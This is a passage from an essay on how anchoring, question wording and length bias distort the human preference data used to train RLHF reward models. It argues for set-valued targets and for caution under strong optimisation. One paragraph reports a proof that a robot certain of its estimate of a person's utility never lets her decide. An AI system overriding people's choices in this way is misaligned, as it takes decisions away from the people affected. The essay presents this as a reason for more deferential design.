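The changes described so far were unintended, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately tried to change people's answers. Their participants watched pairs of short clips from a simple computer game and said which they preferred. In the game, a vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one point for each coin and 50 points for reaching a goal.

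Suppose the vehicle in one clip wanders off and collects coins, while in the other it heads for the goal but doesn't get there before the clip ends. A person who adds up the points prefers the first clip, and a person who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second, even if both agree on what every coin and move is worth. Inferring those values from people's choices requires assuming which rule they follow, and a reward model trained on the wrong assumption may learn the wrong values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried to make people follow the assumed rule.

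| Change | People per group | Towards adding up points | Towards judging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the relevant figure for each clip | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No clear change |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

For the last row, a control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The wording had a small effect, and the statistical tests treat each choice as a separate observation, although each group had only nine people. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to steer people towards one rule significantly steered them towards another. A developer who rewords the question can therefore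 change the data without knowing in which direction.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the underlying reward function stayed the same and only its expression changed. The assumption is reasonable in their experiment because they set the points themselves and taught them to every participant before asking for preferences. A new question does not alter what a coin is worth in the game. The learned rewards also give the assumption some support. When the researchers interpreted people's choices using the rule they had steered them towards, the resulting rewards usually led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group. This would be hard to explain if the participants had stopped caring about the points. (The main exception was the group that had learned to add up points, whose choices led to worse results.)

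Labellers have no list of points for chatbot replies, so the assumption is much less secure there. If a developer asks which reply is more accurate instead of which one people prefer, labellers may express the same values differently or come to care more about accuracy.

One could test this by measuring people's values in other ways, without steering them. After the experiment, all the participants could play the game themselves and say how many extra moves they would make for a coin. If the groups played alike and gave the same exchange rate, the question had changed only how they answered. If those who had been asked about immediate outcomes now took long detours for coins, the question had also changed what they valued. For chatbot replies, labellers from both groups could return a week later and pick replies for their own use. Such a test might well have shown a change in values among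 the students who considered paying for a poetry reading, since the opening question affected whether they would attend for free.

### Replies that differ only in length

If people respond to an attribute in a stable way, a reward model that responds to it differently has missed part of their preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences, and their result for length is a good test case. They took 100 questions from real users and had GPT-4o lengthen an answer to each without changing anything else. GPT-4o then shortened the longer version, so that it had rewritten both replies in each pair.

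On average, four reward models gave the longer reply the higher score in 60.1 percent of cases. Three people judged each pair, and of the 89 pairs with a clear majority, people preferred the longer reply in only 30 (33.7 percent). If people had been indifferent to length, a split this uneven would have occurred by chance only about three times in a thousand.

However, people did not agree much about particular pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9 percent, counting a unanimous vote as 100 and a two-to-one vote as 67. Three people choosing at random would average 75 percent, or a little less if they sometimes called a tie. The votes support an average preference for shorter replies, but they are weak evidence of which longer replies were worse than their shorter versions.

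This may explain what happened when Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with 1,000 extra examples in which a lengthened reply was marked as worse. The models' preference for longer replies fell by 15 percentage points, bringing it closer to the human average. But their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3 points, with a confidence interval from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise.

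The study does not show that the human benchmark is stable, because nobody judged the same pair twice. Agreement between people would not measure stability either, since people who disagree may each be consistent. The judges also saw both versions side by side, which makes padding easy to spot, while a reward model scores each reply separately. A person who read only the longer reply might not have minded its length.

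Other data on how people respond to length are mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues found about the same relationship between length and human choices in a sample of 2,500 training examples as in their rewritten pairs, which suggests that the side-by-side format was not the whole explanation. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the preferred and rejected replies had the same average length, 49.5 words. Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, mention earlier studies in which length and human preferences were correlated.

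A reward model can also learn to score longer replies higher when no labeller prefers them. Wu flipped half of the labels at random, which removed any information about which reply was better, and the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A reward model trained on uninformative labels seems to default to scoring by length, so higher scores for long replies are not in themselves evidence that people prefer them.

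### An arbitrary number before the judgement

Ariely and colleagues gave people an irrelevant number before asking them to value wine. None of these studies did this with annotators before they judged a reply, so the inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms show that rating levels change, but not that an anchor caused the change.

An experiment could follow the classroom procedure. Each annotator would roll dice to get a number from 1 to 100, say whether a reply deserves a higher or lower rating than that number, and then rate it. Later, the annotator would compare the same replies in pairs without giving numbers. The researchers would divide the annotators into those with high rolls and those with low rolls, train separate reward models on each group's ratings and comparisons, and check whether the models rank new replies differently.

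Rolling the dice once per annotator would probably not affect her comparisons. A harder test would use a new roll for every reply, like the new card for every product, so that a poor reply sometimes got a high anchor and a better one a low anchor. If the ratings reversed but the later comparisons did not, the anchor would have changed only the ratings. If the comparisons reversed too, a reward model trained on them would learn an order produced by the dice.

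## Whether the stable features amount to a target that a reward model can miss

A reward model that scores a string of repeated word fragments above a clear answer seems wrong, because labellers prefer the clear answer whatever number they have just seen. We can say this without knowing which number brought out a labeller's real opinion, or whether she had one beforehand.

The same argument applies to any feature that recurs under every anchor. People wanted more money for longer noises whether they had considered 10 cents or 50, so a model that assigns longer noises a lower price contradicts both groups' preferences. The argument's two premises are that the feature recurs and that whatever recurs belongs to the target. Most of the objections concern the second.

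### A set of utility functions

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options a person likes better. A single function can represent her preferences only if they are complete, meaning that for any two options she either prefers one or is indifferent. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped this assumption and kept the other standard axioms of expected utility theory. They proved that a set of utility functions can then represent her preferences over lotteries, which are options that give prizes with known probabilities. She considers lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an average utility. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent.

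The set is also unique in a well-defined sense, though some additions make no difference. For example, we can add the average of two functions already in the set, because the average ranks A above B whenever both of them do.

For anchoring, we can write one utility function for each anchor to describe the answers people give after seeing it. These functions share the stable features of preference and differ in the arbitrary ones. The target is the set of all these functions, and a reward model misses it when it ranks B above A although every function ranks A above B. If the functions disagree about A and B, the model can rank them either way without error.

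The theorem shows that if people's preferences are incomplete but otherwise orderly, a set of functions is a suitable way to describe them. It doesn't prove that people who answer differently after different anchors have incomplete preferences, because they may have complete preferences that anchors disturb. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identifies the preferences that can be described by a set of functions that each give a higher value to a strictly preferred option and equal values to options the person is indifferent between. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) builds the whole family of "admissible utility functions" from the trade-offs a person is willing to make.

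### The noise and the drink

The trades between noise and vinegar can serve as an example. To avoid a drink, people would listen for up to 82 seconds on average after the one-minute anchor and 162 seconds after the three-minute anchor. To keep things simple, we can treat the three sizes of drink as one average drink and assume that every second of noise is equally bad. If someone hears *s* seconds of noise and has *d* drinks, her utility is

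*u*(*s*, *d*) = −*s* − *k* × *d*

where *k* is the number of seconds of noise that would be as bad as one drink. Every value of *k* from 82 to 162 gives an admissible function.

The table compares these functions with three models. One uses a *k* of 100 and another uses a *k* of 300. The third has the signs wrong, so it adds a point for each second of noise and 100 points for each drink.

| Choice | All admissible functions | *k* = 100 | *k* = 300 | Wrong signs |
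|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds or the drink | Noise | Noise | Noise | Drink (miss) |
| 120 seconds or the drink | They disagree | Drink | Noise | Noise |
| 200 seconds or the drink | Drink | Drink | Noise (miss) | Noise (miss) |
| 100 or 200 seconds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 (miss) |

The model with a *k* of 100 makes no errors, although 100 is no more correct than 90 or 150. The model with a *k* of 300 has the right signs for both attributes but errs whenever the noise lasts between 162 and 300 seconds. The model with the wrong signs errs even when the options differ only in how long the noise lasts.

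If the noise is shortened from 120 seconds to 119, functions with a *k* below 119 still favour the drink, and those with a higher *k* still favour the noise. The drink and 120 seconds of noise are therefore not equally bad, because if they were, removing one second would make the noise the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such a pair a preferential gap. An ordinary reward model can't represent one, because it gives each option a single score and would treat an even split among labellers as a tie. The paper mentions several alternatives, including utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers.

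Checking choices one at a time is too lenient, however. Suppose a system uses a *k* of 162 in some conversations and 82 in others, and a person is due to have one drink. Using 162, the system replaces the drink with 150 seconds of noise. Later, using 82, it replaces the 150 seconds with one drink and 50 seconds of noise. Each trade is an improvement under some admissible function, but the person ends up with her original drink plus 50 seconds of noise, which is worse than the drink alone under every admissible function. A reward model could learn to behave like this from people whose exchange rates follow their anchors, so it needs to use one admissible rate consistently.

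### Where the limits of the band come from

Ariely and colleagues tried only two anchors, which produced the figures of 82 and 162 seconds. A ten-minute anchor might have raised the average to 300 seconds, and then a *k* of 300 would be admissible too. Trying more anchors can only add functions to the set, so it may admit a model previously counted as wrong but can't exclude one already admitted. The band probably wouldn't widen forever, because anchors seem to work best within a plausible range. The model with the wrong signs would still be wrong unless some opening question could make people want vinegar, as the questions about paying for poetry made some students want to hear it.

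The limits are also averages from two separate groups of people. Someone who hates noise might have a *k* of 40 after the one-minute anchor and 70 after the three-minute anchor, so a model with a *k* of 100 would be wrong for her. Finding one person's band would require asking her the same questions after different anchors, preferably far enough apart that she forgets her earlier answers.

The band should widen only when a person's answers change because of irrelevant features of the elicitation. If she learns that the noise could damage her hearing and then refuses to listen for more than ten seconds, she has a reason for changing her mind, and her old rate shouldn't remain admissible just because she once used it. To apply this rule, someone has to decide which features are irrelevant. This is easy for social security digits but harder for the wording of a question, which may remind people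 of something that matters to them.

Another option is to define the target as an average over contexts. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A. For the noise and the drink, the average of the two groups is 122 seconds, so a model that used 100 would be off by 22. But this average depends on how often each anchor occurs. If three-quarters of the participants had considered three minutes, it would have been 142. Ghafouri and colleagues think averaging makes sense when people give different weights to legitimate considerations, but not when their answers follow the wording or the order of presentation.

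### What strong optimisation does

Suppose a system is responsible for someone who is due to have ten of these drinks, and it may replace any of them with noise. The table shows what each model would do and how much better (positive) or worse (negative) the result would be, in seconds of noise.

| Model | Action | By its own score | If *k* = 82 | If *k* = 162 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 100 | Replaces ten drinks at 90 seconds each | +100 | −80 | +720 |
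| *k* = 300 | Replaces ten drinks at 200 seconds each | +1,000 | −1,180 | −380 |
| Wrong signs | Adds ten drinks and 900 seconds of noise | +1,900 | −1,720 | −2,520 |

With a *k* of 300, the score goes up while the result gets worse under every admissible function, which is the pattern Goodhart's law describes. The more drinks the system can replace, the greater the harm. With the wrong signs, the system would keep adding drinks and noise until one of them ran out.

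The model with a *k* of 100 can also do harm. Its choice is a small mistake by one admissible standard and a large improvement by another, but strong optimisation makes the system act as if the matter were settled. If a language model starts out equally likely to recommend 90 seconds of noise or the drink, and its developers train it with the usual penalty for drifting from this starting point, weak optimisation (β = 10) will make it recommend the noise 73 percent of the time if *k* is 100 and 31 percent of the time if *k* is 82. Under strong optimisation (β = 1), these figures become more than 99.9 percent and less than 0.1 percent, so an arbitrary difference in the exchange rate produces nearly opposite behaviour.

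A more cautious system would keep the whole band and make a trade only if every admissible function favoured it. It would replace drinks at 60 seconds each, but between 82 and 162 seconds it would ask the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a formal reason to build systems like this. In their model, a robot learns from a person's choices and then acts, does nothing or lets her decide. They prove that if she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty about her utility function, letting her decide is never its best option. In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned from 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never let her decide.

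Benavoli and colleagues also prove that someone who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational, because she may choose differently next time. They suggest that people may settle such choices by mentally weighting several utility functions. For instance, giving the 82-second function a weight of 77.5 percent and the 162-second function the rest produces a *k* of 100. An anchor could work by shifting these weights. A system that took 100 to be her true rate would treat any choice that didn't fit that rate as a mistake, so it would have less reason to ask her.

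The system's question may contain an anchor, and her answer may not reveal a preference that existed before she was asked. But asking her leaves the decision with the person who has to hear the noise or have the drink, and that may matter more where there is no correct rate to find.

### Consistency with earlier answers

Ariely and colleagues would object to calling any of these stable features a target, because people can look consistent just by fitting each answer to the ones before it. They accept that the usual economic theory, which requires only that people choose consistently, may describe choices well in narrow circumstances.

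Memory can't easily explain why people with different anchors agree, though it can explain why one person's answers are consistent. A student who starts at $10 and another who starts at $60 both rank the keyboard above the trackball. If all order came from precedent, some students should have settled on the opposite order. First answers are even better evidence that some order has another source, because they have no precedent, and they too were somewhat higher for longer noises.

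However, the students may have agreed because they had similar beliefs about prices. Anyone who has been to a computer shop can guess that a cordless keyboard costs more than a trackball, whether or not she wants either. If the students answered this way, a reward model trained on their answers could still be wrong, but about what things cost rather than what people want.

This is a serious problem for the classroom results and a smaller one for the noise. The noise has no market price, but people wanted more money to listen to it for longer. They may have believed that longer jobs generally pay more, but that can't explain the vinegar trades, which involved no money and in which people accepted longer noises to avoid larger drinks. To separate beliefs about prices from wants, researchers could offer students one of two products as a gift they must keep and use. If students with a keyboard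 at home took the trackball but named a higher price for the keyboard, their prices would have reflected what the products cost.

Labellers also share beliefs about what other people value. They may agree that a polite, well-organised reply is better because they have learned what a good reply is supposed to look like, even if they would rather read a blunt one. A reward model can fail to predict this agreement, but the agreement may not show what the labellers would choose for themselves.

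### Becker's random consumers

An orderly response can also come from the situation instead of the person. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker (not Gordon Becker, after whom the pricing procedure is named) imagined consumers who choose at random from what they can afford. Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker’s Irrational Consumer*, explains that such consumers still buy less of a good, on average, when its price rises.

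Suppose a woman spends all her money on wine and chocolates but divides it between them at random. On average, she spends half on each. The chocolates cost $10 a box.

| Situation | Money | Price of wine | Average bottles | Average boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $60 | $10 | 3 | 3 |
| The price of wine doubles | $60 | $20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| It doubles, and she gets $30 more | $90 | $20 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

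In the last row she can still afford her old average of three bottles and three boxes, but on average she now buys less wine and more chocolates, as economists would expect of someone who had weighed the new prices. Although she doesn't prefer anything to anything else, her averages also satisfy a standard test of rationality, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, someone who chose one combination when she could have afforded another shouldn't choose the other when she can still afford the first. Her averages pass because the new one would have cost $67.50 at the old prices, more than the $60 she had, so she couldn't have chosen it then.

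Becker also considered consumers who act out of inertia, trying to do whatever they did before (Peck 2004, *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and the Becker Irrationality Argument*). They resemble the people Ariely and colleagues describe, whose first answer becomes a precedent. The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker hadn't really eliminated rationality, because his consumers still take market prices as given (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*).

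Random choice can't explain most of the stable features in the anchoring experiments, though. Becker's result depends on a budget, which forces even people who choose at random to buy less of something, on average, when its price rises. Nothing similar forces people to charge more for a longer noise. Someone who named a random price between 5 cents and $1 would ask for the same amount, on average, for 10 seconds as for 60. Similarly, a labeller who chose at random between two replies would pick each one half the time. Researchers who study demand have used Becker's random consumers as a baseline, and *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that did so.

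The same check shows that the participants' apparent dislike of longer noises in the vinegar experiment is weak evidence of a stable preference. Someone who went down the list of noises, choosing the noise up to a random line and the drink after that, would seem to dislike longer noises even if she didn't care how long they lasted. But on average she would stop at the same point for small and large drinks. The participants accepted longer noises to avoid larger drinks, which random stopping can't explain. A researcher should therefore check whether random answers to the same questions would produce a regularity before counting it as part of the target.

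### Stable biases

A preference that passes this check may still be a consistent mistake. If labellers favour confident replies whatever anchor they see, every function in the set will reward confidence. A reward model that gave confidence no weight would then count as missing the target, even though it might serve people better than their own judgements do.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe a version of this problem that no consistency test can detect. An annotator may always take "helpful" to mean "informative", while the developers meant emotionally supportive or practically useful. She will answer consistently and sincerely, but she will be answering a different question from the one the developers intended. Finding such misreadings requires other methods, such as interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria.

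It is also hard to tell a bias from a preference by looking at choices alone. Someone who always picks the shorter noise may dislike noise, or may love it and consistently choose badly. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out that people reliably act against their own preferences. Tan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This makes it implausible that someone always picks what she hates, and it gives more weight to decisions she has thought about for longer. The assumption is reasonable, but choices alone can't confirm it.

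We can reduce the problem by asking people about the bias, just as showing an employer the same résumé under both names gives her a chance to treat the applicants alike. Developers could show labellers that they favour confident replies and ask whether they want a model to do the same. If most say no, the preference has failed a more important test than staying stable across anchors. If they say yes, developers who still consider it a bias need a standard other than the labellers' preferences. Stable preferences make it possible for a model to be wrong about what people express, but satisfying those preferences isn't necessarily good for them.

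### How much the shared features settle

The features that all the functions share may also be too few to be useful. For noises of up to eight minutes, the admissible functions disagree about whether to take the noise or the drink only between 82 and 162 seconds, which is 17 percent of the range. But if the system only offered noises of 100 to 150 seconds, the shared features would never settle that choice. This matters for reward models because close cases are the hardest to score, and they become more common as the language model improves. Once the language model no longer writes gibberish, most of the replies that labellers compare will be good in different ways.

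Agreeing that helpfulness and caution are both good doesn't settle how much of one to give up for the other. Preference reversals make the problem worse. If someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot, and choosing and pricing are both legitimate ways to measure preference, then the two methods give no shared ranking of the bets.

In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, a user asked whether Kanye is a good role model, and one annotator rated the same neutral reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. They suggest that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, so the rating depended on which interpretation came to mind. A set with one function for each interpretation wouldn't determine whether the neutral reply is better than one that takes a side, but both functions would presumably rank the neutral reply above one that made up a crime.

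Ghafouri and colleagues use similar reasoning to classify inconsistent ratings. They expect the order of harm to stay the same even when a rater has competing ways of looking at a request, so when she rates a clearly less harmful request as much more harmful, they suspect she has no real opinion. In terms of sets, a constructed preference is a set of several functions that still have something in common, while a missing opinion leaves so many functions that they share almost nothing.

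The band can also narrow for good reasons. Hoeffler and Ariely found that preferences tend to settle as people gain experience with real trade-offs. Someone who has listened to two minutes of the noise and tasted the drink several times may give much the same rate whatever the anchor. But experience doesn't always help, since repeating the noise nine times didn't make the groups with different anchors converge. Where the band stays wide, more comparisons under the same conditions will only measure the effect of those conditions more precisely. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that optimising harder against such data fits a model more tightly to measurement error.

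### Preferences that the system helps to form

The idea of a fixed set may be a mistake. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people construct their preferences and have no complete ranking of options to reveal. If so, the functions in the set describe the preferences a person would construct under different procedures, not preferences she already has.

Slovic's view is compatible with a set-valued target, provided the preferences people construct have something in common. A cook may have no recipe in mind and make a different soup every day, yet never put soap in it. We can predict that she will reject soup with soap in it tomorrow without supposing that she has already decided what to make. But such a target can exclude bad soups without specifying which good one she wants.

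In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a more difficult problem. They argue that asking about a preference helps to shape it, and that AI systems used for long periods will influence what their users come to want. They cite research showing that choosing something can make people like it more, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. A system with a *k* of 300 might therefore recommend three or four minutes of noise so often that its users come to consider this a fair exchange for avoiding a drink. Their answers would then fall within a new band that includes 300, and the system would no longer be in error even though it had not changed.

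To prevent this, developers could measure the set before people use the system, or exclude answers that the system has influenced. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and a system that held them to their old preferences would ignore what they had learned. Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences develop instead of matching a fixed target. They want changes in people's values to remain coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, be free of manipulation and have those people's support on reflection.

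These conditions give developers grounds to object to the system with a *k* of 300, even after its users have come to agree with it. But the conditions also require some stability, because we have to ask someone whether she supports a change on reflection, and her answer may depend on how we ask. If she approves of her new preferences after one question and regrets them after another, her judgment of those preferences varies with the question, just as the preferences themselves did.

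### Norms as the target

Tan and colleagues would abandon preferences as the target. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. They think this is already closer to what developers do, because labellers usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it. The labellers' answers are evidence about a standard, and the model should match that standard.

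Treating the target as a standard for good replies handles stable biases better than treating it as a set of preferences. Labellers who always favour flattery can still be wrong about what a good assistant would say. A reward model can also miss this target when labellers have no settled preferences. For example, a reply that recommends a dangerous dose falls short of the standard for medical advice even if the labeller who read it had no opinion.

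Tan and colleagues don't dismiss preferences completely. They say people evaluate options in several respects, weigh those evaluations against one another, and then decide. This fits the vinegar experiment well. People could evaluate the noises and the drinks separately, and they treated larger drinks and longer noises as worse after either anchor. The anchor affected how they weighed the noises against the drinks.

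Tan and colleagues are probably too confident about everyday choices. They think a single reward function can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, because people often know how to weigh quality against cost. The classroom results suggest that even shoppers may know which product is better without a settled view of how much more it is worth.

Anchors affect norms too, because someone has to ask people what the norms should be. Participants in the punitive damages experiment were judging what a company deserved, not what they wanted for themselves. They largely agreed on which cases were worse but named very different sums. A committee setting a standard for how much helpfulness an assistant should give up for caution might have the same difficulty, and the first figure proposed could influence the result.

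A norm can still set a standard where there is no fact to measure. There may be no fact about whether 30 or 35 miles per hour is the right limit for a street, but once a town has chosen 30, someone who drives at 35 is breaking the limit. Similarly, people could agree that an assistant should treat one drink as equal to 100 seconds of noise, while knowing that 90 or 150 would be just as defensible. A model that used 150 would then miss the agreed standard, although it wouldn't contradict anything stable in their preferences. Where people would rather not fix a rate, Tan and colleagues think a good assistant should admit that the choice is hard, help the person understand it and leave the decision to them.
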